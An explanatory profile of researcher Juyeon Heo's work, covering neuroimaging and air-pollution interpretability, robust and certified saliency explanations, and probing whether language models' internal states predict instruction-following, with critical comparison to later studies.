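# Juyeon Heo: interpretability research in Korea, at Cambridge and at Apple

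## Education, research posts and main collaborators

Juyeon Heo is a machine-learning researcher who started out at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea and moved to the University of Cambridge for a PhD in 2021. Most of Heo's papers are about interpretability, which tries to explain why a neural network gives the output it does. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so a network can be very accurate without its users knowing what that accuracy depends on. Heo studied this problem first in networks that process images and scientific measurements, and later in language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and can answer written requests. Heo did nearly all of this work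 with co-authors.

### Sungkyunkwan University, 2014–2021

Most of the dates for Heo's career come from Heo's *CV* (2025), dated 22 August 2025. Heo studied for a bachelor's degree in global business administration at Sungkyunkwan University from March 2014 to August 2018. Heo then switched to electrical and computer engineering, completing a master's at the same university under Taesup Moon from September 2018 to August 2020. During the master's, Heo was also a teaching assistant on two neural-network courses.

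Moon is an electrical engineer with a Stanford doctorate who runs the M.IND Lab. M.IND Lab's *Current Projects* divides the group's research into adaptive machine learning, meaning methods that work without large labelled datasets or keep learning as tasks change, and trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make algorithms explainable, fair and robust. Heo's work with Moon falls in the second area and includes two applied papers, both accepted by journals in October 2019.

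### Interpreting models of brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of the brain called voxels. A model can learn from these scans to predict, for example, whether a person is in pain. In *Toward a unified framework for interpreting machine-learning models in neuroimaging*, published in *Nature Protocols*, Kohoutová, Heo and colleagues asked how a researcher could find out why such a model works, and so when it will fail. Heo was the second of seven authors, three of whom were from Moon's department.

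One difficulty is that a whole-brain scan yields about 100,000 features, while a typical study has tens or hundreds of participants, so a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Confounds are another difficulty. If people move their heads more when they are in pain, a model can predict pain from the movement rather than from brain activity, and it will then fail on a dataset in which people lie still.

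Kohoutová and colleagues proposed a framework with three levels of assessment. At the model level, the researcher studies the responses of the model as a whole, including how accurate it is on new people and other scanners, and whether head movement alone can predict its output, which would be a bad sign. At the feature level, the researcher looks for the voxels or regions that carry the prediction. At the biology level, the researcher compares those regions with findings from other studies, including invasive studies in animals. Kohoutová and colleagues did not want this comparison to rule out surprises, since a result that conflicts with the literature may be a new finding. That is reasonable, but it means that researchers can rarely reject a model on the biology level alone.

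They demonstrated the framework on scans of 59 people. On some trials participants felt painful heat, and on others they looked at photographs of an ex-partner, a standard way to induce feelings of social rejection. Each person completed eight trials of each kind, for a total of 944. The main model was a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the trial as "heat" or "rejection" depending on whether the sum is above or below a threshold.

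When the authors trained the model on 58 people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every participant, it was right on 92% of trials. A second test, which split the data into eight parts, gave 96%. The second split balanced the two conditions but did not keep each person's trials together, so the model could be trained on some of a person's trials and tested on the rest. This overlap probably explains at least some of the gap, and it makes 92% the better estimate of the model's accuracy on a new person.

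A "virtual lesion" analysis then tested which parts of the brain the model needed by deleting the weights for one of seven large brain networks at a time and measuring accuracy again. Accuracy fell to 84% without the visual network, but stayed at 92% or 93% without any one of the other six. The frontoparietal network, one of those six, still held information, since it reached 77% on its own, where guessing gives 50%. Several networks carried overlapping information, and this kind of lesion test detects only what the rest of the brain cannot replace.

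The visual network on its own reached 82% accuracy, but this calls for caution because one condition involved looking at photographs of people and the other involved heat on the skin. In a comparison with a database that links brain maps to psychological terms, the model's weights favouring "heat" matched terms such as "pain" and "sensation", while those favouring "rejection" matched "face", "face recognition" and "objects". A model with 92% accuracy on this task may therefore be detecting, in good part, that somebody is looking at a face. The accuracy figure would not reveal this, which makes it one of the paper's clearest cases for interpretability.

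For a linear model the weights themselves can be drawn on a picture of the brain. A deep network has no such single set of weights, so the authors also trained a small convolutional neural network, a type that scans its input for local patterns, and explained it with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the network's score for one answer, such as "heat", and passes that score back through the network layer by layer. The rule for each step is

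R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, z_ij is the amount that unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, and z_j is the total that unit j received. If a unit has relevance 10 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two units below it, they get relevance 7.5 and 2.5. Repeating this step down to the input gives every voxel a score, which is positive if the voxel was evidence for the answer and negative if it was evidence against it.

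The result is one kind of saliency map, a picture or list that scores how much each part of an input mattered to a model's prediction. Kohoutová and colleagues averaged the maps over participants and found them similar to the maps from the linear methods. Agreement between two quite different models is some evidence that the maps reflect the data rather than a quirk of one algorithm. But the researchers presented the deep-network analysis only as an example. They noted that only one earlier brain-imaging study had used the technique and that they had not tried their check for confounds on nonlinear models.

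They also tested how well two older models of pain could tell apart four conditions: painful heat, harmless warmth, photographs of ex-partners (rejection) and photographs of friends. The models' patterns of accuracy were similar, with a correlation of 0.71. But one model separated painful heat widely from the other conditions, while the other placed heat and rejection closer together, so models that both predict pain may have learned different things about it.

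### Estimating air pollution

The second applied paper, *Estimating PM2.5 concentration of the conterminous United States* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2020), used the same explanation method on a different kind of map. PM2.5 is the mass of airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, which are harmful because they travel deep into the lungs. Ground monitors measure it only where they are installed, so the team set out to estimate its daily average at ground level across the 48 adjoining states for 2011. Heo was the third author and Moon the last.

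Their inputs were weather data, land use and aerosol optical depth, a satellite measure of how much the particles in a column of air block sunlight. Some recent methods had estimated pollution at a location from that location's inputs alone. A convolutional network can also use inputs from the surrounding area, which makes sense because pollution drifts. The team tested the network on a general split of the data, and on periods and locations held back from training. The test on new locations matters most, because such a model is meant to estimate pollution where there are no monitors.

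Park and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with recent alternatives and found that information from nearby locations improved the estimates. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much each input mattered, and identified several informative ones. A weighted average of PM2.5 was still a useful input even for the convolutional network, which suggests that the network did not recover all of that information from the weather and satellite data. Such a ranking shows which inputs the network relied on, not what causes pollution, and when two weather variables rise and fall together the network may rely on either.

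Both applied papers depend on the relevance scores describing the model fairly. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, a paper for the 2019 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Heo, Sunghwan Joo and Moon showed that a network's explanations can change with little loss of accuracy. Researchers should therefore test the stability of an explanation as well as the accuracy of the model.

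### Berlin and Cambridge

From March to August 2020, Heo was a visiting student with Klaus-Robert Müller at the Technical University of Berlin. Müller works on machine learning and its use in the sciences, including neuroscience, and is one of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind both applied papers. Heo then worked as a researcher in Moon's lab from September 2020 to August 2021. Heo's CV lists the lab at Sungkyunkwan throughout that period, although M.IND Lab's *Principal Investigator* dates Moon's appointment at Seoul National University to March 2021.

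Heo began her Cambridge PhD on 1 October 2021, in the engineering department's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. Her supervisor is Adrian Weller, who researches trustworthy machine learning, including fairness, interpretability and robustness. A Cambridge Trust scholarship paid for the first three years. The lab's undated profile, *Juyeon Heo*, lists her interests as interpretability, causality and fairness, and mentions a recent interest in explanations that hold up when someone manipulates the input or the model, which was also the concern of the 2019 paper.

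Heo also continued to work with Joo, the co-author from 2019. dblp's *Juyeon Heo*, an entry in a public bibliography of computer science, lists a second paper they wrote about robust explanations, with Moon and Weller, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023. That year Heo and Weller also wrote two papers with Matthew Wicker, one on training networks so that their explanations stay stable and one on learning from explanations that people provide. Vihari Piratla worked on the second. Piratla, Heo and Weller then wrote a paper on uncertainty in explanations that use human concepts, and another, presented at the COLING conference in 2025, on language models that make decisions from collections of features.

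Some of the Cambridge work lies outside this line of research. In 2023, Heo published a paper with Pingfan Song, Weiyang Liu and Weller on magnetic resonance fingerprinting, a scanning technique that measures several properties of tissue at once. Building physics into the decoding step improved the results. Other joint papers cover more efficient ways to adapt large models and whether "concept bottleneck" models, which predict human-readable concepts before giving an answer, use the right part of the input for each concept. Heo is one of several authors on most of these papers. Heo's interest in medicine lasted, and it is the interest named in the Apple fellowship.

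### Apple and Google

In 2024 Heo became one of 21 Apple Scholars in AIML, a fellowship for PhD students in artificial intelligence and machine learning. Apple (2024) listed Heo's field as "AI for Health and Wellness". Each scholar receives funding during the PhD, internship opportunities and a mentor among Apple's researchers. Apple set the research and travel support and the mentoring at two years when it introduced the programme, but its 2024 announcement gives no length. Heo's CV dates the fellowship from September 2024, the month the Cambridge scholarship ended. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering wrote in a notice, *Juyeon Heo receives an Apple Scholar in AIML PhD fellowship*, that the research aims at trustworthy AI in healthcare, with a focus on whether deep networks and language models generalise and whether people can interpret them.

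From March to September 2024 Heo was an intern in Apple's health AI team, studying how language models follow instructions when they serve as personal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Two papers resulted, both co-authored with Christina Heinze-Deml and Jaya Narain. One examines whether a model's internal state predicts that it will follow an instruction, and the other whether a model can detect when it has failed to follow one. Apple's programme for the *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2025* (2025) gives Heo's affiliation as Cambridge. It gives no outside affiliation for Heinze-Deml or Narain, which is how it lists Apple staff.

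In June 2025 Heo started as a student researcher at Google in London, on the factuality team (which works on whether a model's statements are true) for Gemini, Google's family of language models. This is Heo's last dated position. On 22 August 2025, Heo's CV listed it alongside a Cambridge PhD still in progress, and listed no permanent job at Apple. As of 4 February 2026, Heo's dblp entry had no publication later than 2025.

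## Work with Moon and Weller on reliable explanations

Three papers from 2023, all co-authored by Weller, respond to the weakness that Heo's 2019 paper exposed. They cover how to train a network to give stable explanations, how to prove that the explanations are stable, and how to use people's explanations to keep a network from relying on the wrong features.

All three use the input gradient. For each input feature, such as a pixel, it gives the rate at which the model's output (or its error) changes when that feature changes slightly. Drawn as a picture, the gradient is a basic saliency map, and many of the more elaborate maps start from it.

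### Similar explanations for similar inputs

An imperceptible change to an image can rearrange its saliency map without changing how the network classifies it. In their AAAI paper *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues tried to prevent this during training. Earlier defences trained the network to keep the distance between the gradients of neighbouring inputs small, but a network can do this by shrinking the gradients without aligning their directions. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about 1.41 apart. Shrinking both to a tenth of their length reduces the distance to 0.14, but they remain perpendicular. Software rescales a saliency map before displaying it, so a viewer would see no improvement.

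The authors therefore measured the angle between the gradients:

Γ_cos = ½ · (1 − cos(∇g(x + δ), ∇g(x)))

Here g is the network's score for the correct class, x is the input and δ is a small shift. The measure is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. In the example above it stays at 0.5 however much the gradients shrink. The full training loss is

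L = L_CE + E_δ[λ_cos · Γ_cos + λ_ℓ2 · Γ_ℓ2]

L_CE is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, Γ_ℓ2 is the plain distance between the gradients, and the two λ values set how much each term counts. E_δ is an average over random shifts, which the authors approximated with one shift per training step. They kept the distance term because the angle term can make training unstable. When they gave the angle term a very large weight, some networks produced maps that highlighted the edges in any image, regardless of what the network was using. Such maps are extremely stable but give the user almost no information.

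The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. On ImageNet-100, the average similarity between gradient maps before and after random noise rose from 0.79 with ordinary training to 0.94, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. Training with the distance term alone gave a similarity of 0.91, so the angle term accounts for a small part of the gain.

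A separate test checked whether the maps were still useful after an attack. It starts from a blank image, restores pixels in the order the attacked map ranks them, and records the probability the network gives to the correct class. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the average rose from 31.7% to 48.9%. But the new term did not help every kind of map. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the method in Heo's brain and pollution papers, the distance term alone did slightly better (70.3% against 69.7%).

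Joo and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs tuning and is slower than ordinary training, taking about five times as long on ImageNet-100. It also trains on random shifts rather than the worst ones. They described the goal as "probable robustness", so a determined attacker might still find a shift that defeats the method.

### A bound on the worst change

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, wanted a guarantee instead. They considered every input in a box T around x, where each feature can move up or down by at most ε. For feature i, the fragility of the explanation is

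δ_i = max over T of (∂L/∂x_i) − min over T of (∂L/∂x_i)

where L is the network's loss. If δ_i is small, no input in the box can change that part of the explanation by much.

Checking every point in the box is impossible, so Heo and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network multiplies it by 2, the result must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The method carries such ranges forward through the layers to the output, then backward through the gradient calculation. This gives each entry of the gradient a range that contains every value an attacker could reach. The process takes about as much computation as running the network four times. The weights can also be ranges, which covers slight tampering with the model itself.

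The ranges also give a training objective:

L_total = L(f(x)) + α · Σ_i δ_i^cert

δ_i^cert is the computed width of the range for feature i, and α sets how strongly training penalizes wide ranges. If every width reached zero, the gradient would be constant inside the box and the network would behave there like a linear model. This helps explain why strong guarantees can cost accuracy: the training makes the network simpler.

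Testing sampled cases gives weaker evidence, because when an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, a normally trained network resisted the authors' attacks well, but they could not certify its explanations. A certificate is conclusive for its box, but failing to get one doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, because interval calculations can overestimate the range of possible values. They lose track of how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.

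Wicker and colleagues tested six datasets, two of financial data, one of handwritten digits and three of medical images. Only their training method gave meaningful certificates on all six. In the image tests, the attacker tried to move the explanation into a small square in a corner, and the researchers chose by eye how close to that target counted as success. A certificate against this attack therefore does not rule out every other misleading explanation.

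The loss of accuracy varied a lot between datasets. The financial models lost none. On the digits, each increase of 0.01 in the size of the box during training lowered accuracy by about 2%. The loss was 3% on the chest X-rays, 5% on images of skin conditions and 20% on images of blood cells, although Heo and colleagues thought that better tuning could reduce the last figure.

The method also assumes fairly simple layers. It does not handle pooling or batch normalization, two common components of image networks, and its bounds become too loose to be useful on large networks such as VGG16. The largest networks it could handle had a little over half a million parameters. Joo and colleagues could work with larger images and networks partly because their method does not provide a guarantee.

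### Learning from features that people mark as irrelevant

A stable explanation does not help much if the model has learned the wrong thing. Networks that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, for example, have relied on tags that hospitals put on the images. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (NeurIPS 2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues studied training in which a person supplies a mask for each example. The mask m is 1 for every feature that the model should ignore, such as the pixels of the tag, and 0 elsewhere.

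The usual approach penalizes the gradient on the masked features:

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · Σ ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖² + ½β · ‖θ‖²

Here ℓ is the prediction error, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small, which makes the whole model smoother. Heo and colleagues proposed changing the masked features and requiring the answer to stay right:

Σ [ ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max over |ε| ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y) ]

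The second term is the error under the worst change to the masked features, where κ limits the size of the change.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose a model should output 1 for an X-ray showing pneumonia and −1 for one without. Feature a describes the lungs and feature b describes the hospital tag. In the training data, both are 1 for every patient with pneumonia and −1 for everyone else. A linear model f = w_a · a + w_b · b fits these data perfectly whenever w_a + w_b = 1, so the data don't determine how the weight is split between the lungs and the tag. A model with all its weight on the tag will miss a patient with pneumonia whose tag is −1.

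Now add random noise to b, with mean zero and variance σ², and keep the correct answer y the same. For weights that sum to 1, the average squared error is

E[(f − y)²] = w_b² · σ²

This reaches zero only when w_b = 0 and w_a = 1. The tag has become unreliable, so the model does best by using the lungs.

A gradient penalty would also solve this linear example, because the gradient for the tag is w_b everywhere. But a nonlinear network can depend on the tag without being penalized. Its output could be flat near b = −1 and b = 1 and jump from one answer to the other in between. The gradient for the tag would then be zero at every training example, even though the tag determines the answer. Moving the tag from 1 to −1 would reveal the problem, but moving it by 0.1 would not, so κ has to be large enough.

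Heo and colleagues made the general argument for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions that is easier to analyse than neural networks. They showed that setting the gradients to zero at the training points controls the effect of an irrelevant feature only if the whole function is very smooth, which can also weaken its use of the relevant features. For training with perturbations, they derived the bound

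|f(x + [0, δ]) − f(x)| ≤ 2 · C · r · δ_max · f_max

The left side is how much the output changes when the irrelevant second feature moves by δ. C is the largest gap along that feature between a possible input and one on which training has made the error small. The other terms are the function's roughness r, the largest change in the feature, and the largest output. More effective training shrinks C, which can tighten the bound without making the function smoother.

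The worst change is hard to find in practice. The paper's PGD-Ex method searches for it step by step and may miss it. IBP-Ex uses interval bounds, this time on the predictions, and suits only small networks. Markers that cover many pixels are also a problem. In one of the paper's simplified cases, with random noise and a slightly noisy relevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(D + K), where D is the number of marker pixels and K is higher when the relevant feature is less noisy. If K is 9, the weight is 0.9 with one marker pixel but only 0.09 with 91, because the model can average away the noise across the marker. Heo and colleagues therefore also combined perturbations with the gradient penalty.

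The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the group of images where each method did worst.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

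Decoy-MNIST puts a handwritten digit next to a coloured area that gives away the answer in training but is misleading in the test. The coloured area fills half the image, and combining perturbations with the gradient penalty made a very large difference. On the leaf images, where the background is the shortcut, perturbations accounted for most of the improvement, and PGD-Ex did better without the gradient penalty. The researchers had no leaf images from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the backgrounds with a constant colour, which makes the test somewhat favourable to all these methods.

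The skin-lesion results are more worrying. About half of the non-cancerous training images contain a coloured patch, which ordinary networks learn to treat as a sign of a harmless lesion. PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 70.4%. A clinic might well reject that trade-off, even though the model relies less on the patch. Heo and colleagues noted that the masks cover only the patch and may leave other misleading features in place.

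### Objections and later tests

Stability only limits how much an explanation varies, so a stable explanation can be consistently wrong. To address this, Joo and colleagues checked whether the highlighted pixels were enough for the network to recognise the image. Wicker and colleagues deliberately trained financial models on biased labels and found that their method's explanations gave more weight to the sensitive attribute than other methods' did. They still warned against using this in place of a proper fairness evaluation. Both checks are useful, but neither guarantees that an explanation is correct.

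Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether training on explanations changes what a model relies on or only how its explanations look. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. Methods that constrained the explanations increased the share of saliency on the clothing by an average of up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. Training on images with only the clothing visible raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

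This indirectly supports Heo and colleagues' doubts about gradient penalties and their decision to change the inputs instead. The support is only indirect because Dembinsky and colleagues did not test PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex. They also found that the tint was much harder to deal with, because no mask can separate it from the clothing. In one setting with a strong background shortcut, training on the clothing alone improved the model's behaviour, but all six kinds of explanation became less faithful to the model, so fixing a model and explaining it seem to be partly separate problems.

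Wicker and colleagues replied that loose bounds can make certification fail but never make a certificate false. Tighter methods exist, but the exact ones take exponentially longer, so they chose a faster method. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead derives guarantees from a model's behaviour on many noisy copies of an input. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes the literature on certified explanations as "still emergent", and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists certifiable saliency maps among the open problems.

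There may also be ways to get stability with less computation, though without a certificate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links more robust gradient maps to "flatter" solutions, where small changes to the weights have less effect. In a toy example from Joo and colleagues, a technique that favours such solutions brought the gradients closer together without aligning them, so the choice of measure matters here too.

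Human annotation is the main practical obstacle to learning from explanations. Heo and colleagues acknowledged that annotating every image is laborious, and suggested automating it when a marker is easy to recognise. They left incomplete masks to later work. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) took up that problem in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. Their method penalises the largest gradient on the masked features anywhere in a region around each example. It combines the masks from the NeurIPS paper with the aim of the ICLR paper, and one version uses the same interval bounds on gradients.

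Ghitu and colleagues found that IBP-Ex got worse quickly as they removed masks. On Decoy-MNIST, the interval version of their own method held up unless they removed every mask, and they reported that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough. With full masks, it reached 82.3% on the worst group of leaf images, against 76.0% for IBP-Ex with the gradient penalty. IBP-Ex alone again beat the gradient penalty on leaves and skin lesions, though its results varied widely between runs, and it did slightly worse on their version of Decoy-MNIST. Wicker and Piratla also co-wrote the NeurIPS paper, so this is not an independent test. If so few masks are also enough for less artificial markers, much of the annotation work would be unnecessary.

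### Other doctoral work

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* appeared in the journal TMLR in 2025, with Naveen Raman, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and Mateja Jamnik as co-authors. Its question is close to the problem of the hospital tag, because a model that reports "has wings" after looking at the sky gives a misleading explanation even when the report is correct. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists the paper on uncertainty in concept explanations as a 2023 workshop paper, and dblp lists the one on magnetic resonance fingerprinting under the MICCAI 2023 medical imaging conference.

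## Whether a model's internal state predicts that it will follow an instruction

The 2023 papers dealt with which parts of an input a network relies on. At Apple, Heo moved to language models. As a model reads a request, each of its layers computes an internal representation, a list of numbers. Heo studied whether researchers can tell from those numbers if the response will follow the request.

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) called this property "knowing internally". They meant only that the model's internal state correlates with success at following the instruction. A model can have this property without being aware of anything or using the information. Six of the eight authors were at Apple, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

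Heo studied this question because language models often break simple constraints, which is a problem when they act as agents for a user. Software that detected a likely failure before the model started writing could reword the request or ask a person to check the result.

### Five instruction types, one hundred tasks

The usual test of instruction-following is IFEval, a 2023 collection of 541 prompts. It covers 25 kinds of constraint that a simple program can check, such as a maximum number of words. The program checks nothing else, so a dull letter passes if it leaves out a forbidden word.

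IFEval is awkward for studying internal states because its tasks and constraints vary together. For example, if most prompts with a forbidden word asked for poems and most prompts with a required word asked for emails, a classifier trained to predict success might only be separating poems from emails.

Heo and colleagues therefore built a simplified version with five types of instruction, each paired with the same 100 tasks, making 500 prompts. The instructions required the model to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a given number of times, leave placeholders for the user to fill in, or end with a set phrase. They ran the prompts through four fairly small models: Llama 2 (the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions), Mistral 7B and Phi-3 mini.

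This design allows two tests. The first evaluates the classifier on tasks that were not in its training data, using instruction types that were. The second evaluates it on an instruction type that was missing from its training data. If the model's internal state contains a general signal of instruction-following, the classifier should predict success in both tests.

### Linear probes and AUROC

The classifier is a linear probe. Like the linear model of the brain scans, it computes a weighted sum, here of the numbers in a representation h:

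s = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and s is the score. Training adjusts w and b so that prompts whose instructions the model went on to follow get high scores and the others get low ones. Researchers favour simple linear probes because they can use only information that is already accessible in the representation, while a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself.

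A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers computes a representation of every token. Heo and colleagues trained probes on representations from before, during and after the response. The earliest position is the most useful for warning that the model may not follow an instruction, because the model has read the prompt but has not yet written anything.

They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Say three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.5 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC of 0.83 does not mean 83% of predictions are right, because accuracy also depends on the cut-off used to turn scores into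 predictions.

### New tasks and new instruction types

Probes on the early layers reached an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 on unseen tasks before the model had written anything. On unseen instruction types, they reached only 0.50 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. Heo and colleagues concluded that the signal carries over to new tasks but not to new kinds of instruction.

There is a less interesting explanation that fits the same pattern. Some instruction types are much easier than others, and the type is plainly visible in the prompt. Imagine a model that includes required keywords on 90 of 100 prompts but uses a word the right number of times on only 20 of 100. Give every prompt a score equal to the success rate of its type. There are 110 successes and 90 failures, so 9,900 pairs. The score ranks 7,200 of them correctly and 200 wrongly, and the other 2,500 are ties, which count as half.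 The AUROC is

(7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900 ≈ 0.85

This score contains no information about how the model will do on any particular prompt. On a new instruction type, the score would be the same for every prompt, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

The paper lists each model's success rate on each instruction type, which is enough to calculate how well such a score would perform on the real data. The table compares that performance with the probes' performance.

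| Model | Probe, unseen tasks | Score based on type alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The instruction type alone does slightly better for all four models. This comparison holds only if the AUROC pools all five types. The split by task suggests that it does, but the paper does not say so. If so, the headline figures are weak evidence that the representations hold anything beyond which instruction the prompt contains. A separate AUROC within each type would settle whether they do, since every prompt would then share the same constraint.

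### No universal mechanism

Later work also found little sign of a single signal shared by all instructions. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) tested nine tasks that went beyond IFEval's mechanical constraints to include sentiment, formality and topic. They trained a specialist probe for each task and a general probe on all nine, using three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

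The general probe did worse than most of the specialist probes. In Llama 3.1 8B, its average accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.82 for the character-count probe and 0.69 for the topic probe. These averages cover every layer and position, including positions where no probe did better than chance, so the best probes were far more accurate than the averages suggest.

Rocchetti and Ferrara then deleted the information that one probe used and measured the damage to another. They trained a linear probe, removed from the representations the direction it relied on, and repeated this until a new probe had an accuracy below 0.55. They expressed the damage to a second probe as

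drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 counts as a drop of one half, because the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. Removing the information that the general probe used did little harm to most specialist probes. Some tasks did depend on others. In Llama, for example, the topic probe did worse when the researchers removed the information for sentiment or for avoiding a word.

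*Weight Patching* (2026) found that instructions take effect through a common sequence of stages across six IFEval tasks, but the neurons involved overlapped only partly. Restoring the neurons identified for one task usually helped that task most. Models may well follow instructions in a similar way across tasks while using partly different neurons for each, which would explain why Heo and colleagues' probes failed on instruction types they weren't trained on.

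### Signals before and during the response

The two probing studies seem to disagree about timing. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that their probes' scores stayed near 0.5 until the response began, then rose to between 0.85 and 0.95. They concluded that models monitor constraints while writing rather than planning for them in advance.

The way the data was constructed guaranteed this result. The researchers fed each model a prompt together with a response from a fixed collection, partly written by four language models and partly taken from existing text. For the failures, they used a response that was correct for a different version of the prompt. For example, a request for a five-word sentence might be paired with a five-word sentence in one case and a twenty-word sentence in another. These models process text from left to right, so their internal state just before the response is the same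 in both cases, and no probe could tell from it which response the researchers had chosen.

So this result does not count against the claim that a model's state predicts its own success, but it does show that the representations reflect whether a text fits the request once the text is there. Even that signal may not be specific to instructions. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, the directions that the probes used were often more active during ordinary text continuation, with no instruction, than during the tasks. In Llama, they were mostly inactive without an instruction.

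In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test advance prediction more fairly, because they label each prompt by whether the model obeyed it. They trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, using 200 prompts that the model obeyed and 200 that it did not, and tested them on 1,200 others, again split evenly. The probes' AUROC was 0.757 for Qwen3-8B and 0.759 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.549 and 0.518 for the models' stated confidence.

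That is close to the lower end of Heo and colleagues' range, and it comes from newer models and more varied prompts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.76 ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order, and Dong and colleagues called the probes far from reliable. The figures also seem to come from whichever layer did best on the test prompts, which would inflate them slightly. The probes could again have benefited from detecting which constraints were harder.

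### Moving the representation

A correlation leaves open whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. To test this, Heo and colleagues changed the representations while the model was running:

R_new = R + αD

R is the original representation, D is the direction that the probe learned, and α sets how far R is moved along D. For example, if D is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and R is (1, 0), the probe's score is 0.6, leaving out the constant. With α = 0.5, the new representation is (1.3, 0.4) and the score is 1.1. The score rises by α times the squared length of D whatever the prompt, so a higher score doesn't show that the change worked. Testing that requires measuring whether the model follows instructions more often.

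It did, by a modest amount.

| Model | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.71 | 0.74 |

On 500 prompts, these gains amount to 10 to 30 more successes. Pushing in the learned direction gave higher success rates than pushing in random directions, so the gain doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. Heo and co-authors also reported no loss in response quality.

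This is the paper's best evidence that the direction is related to how the model behaves. A direction that only labels the instruction type would be unlikely to help models obey, although a push towards an "easy" type might have side effects. But the authors fitted the direction on the whole dataset, including the prompts they then used to measure the improvement. They noted that results on held-out data were slightly worse, which matters because the gain for Llama 2 7B was only two points.

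*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) suggests one reason why the gains might be small. It found that a linear classifier can separate the representations of different instructions, but that these representations affect later layers nonlinearly. Early layers form a representation of the task, which then selects among different pathways in later layers. If that is right, adding the same vector to every prompt is a crude intervention, and a direction that works well for reading the model's state may not work well for changing it.

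### Phrasing, familiarity and difficulty

Heo and colleagues then tested whether the direction represents how familiar the task is to the model, how difficult the instruction is, or how the prompt is phrased. They modified prompts in each of these ways and compared the resulting changes in the representations with the direction.

The phrasing of the prompt had the closest link to the internal state that predicts whether a model will follow an instruction. Rephrasing keeps the task and the constraint the same, as when "leave out the word *budget*" becomes "do not mention *budget* anywhere in your reply". Heo and co-authors took this to mean that success depends partly on how the model encodes a request, which would help explain why rewording a prompt can turn a failure into a success.

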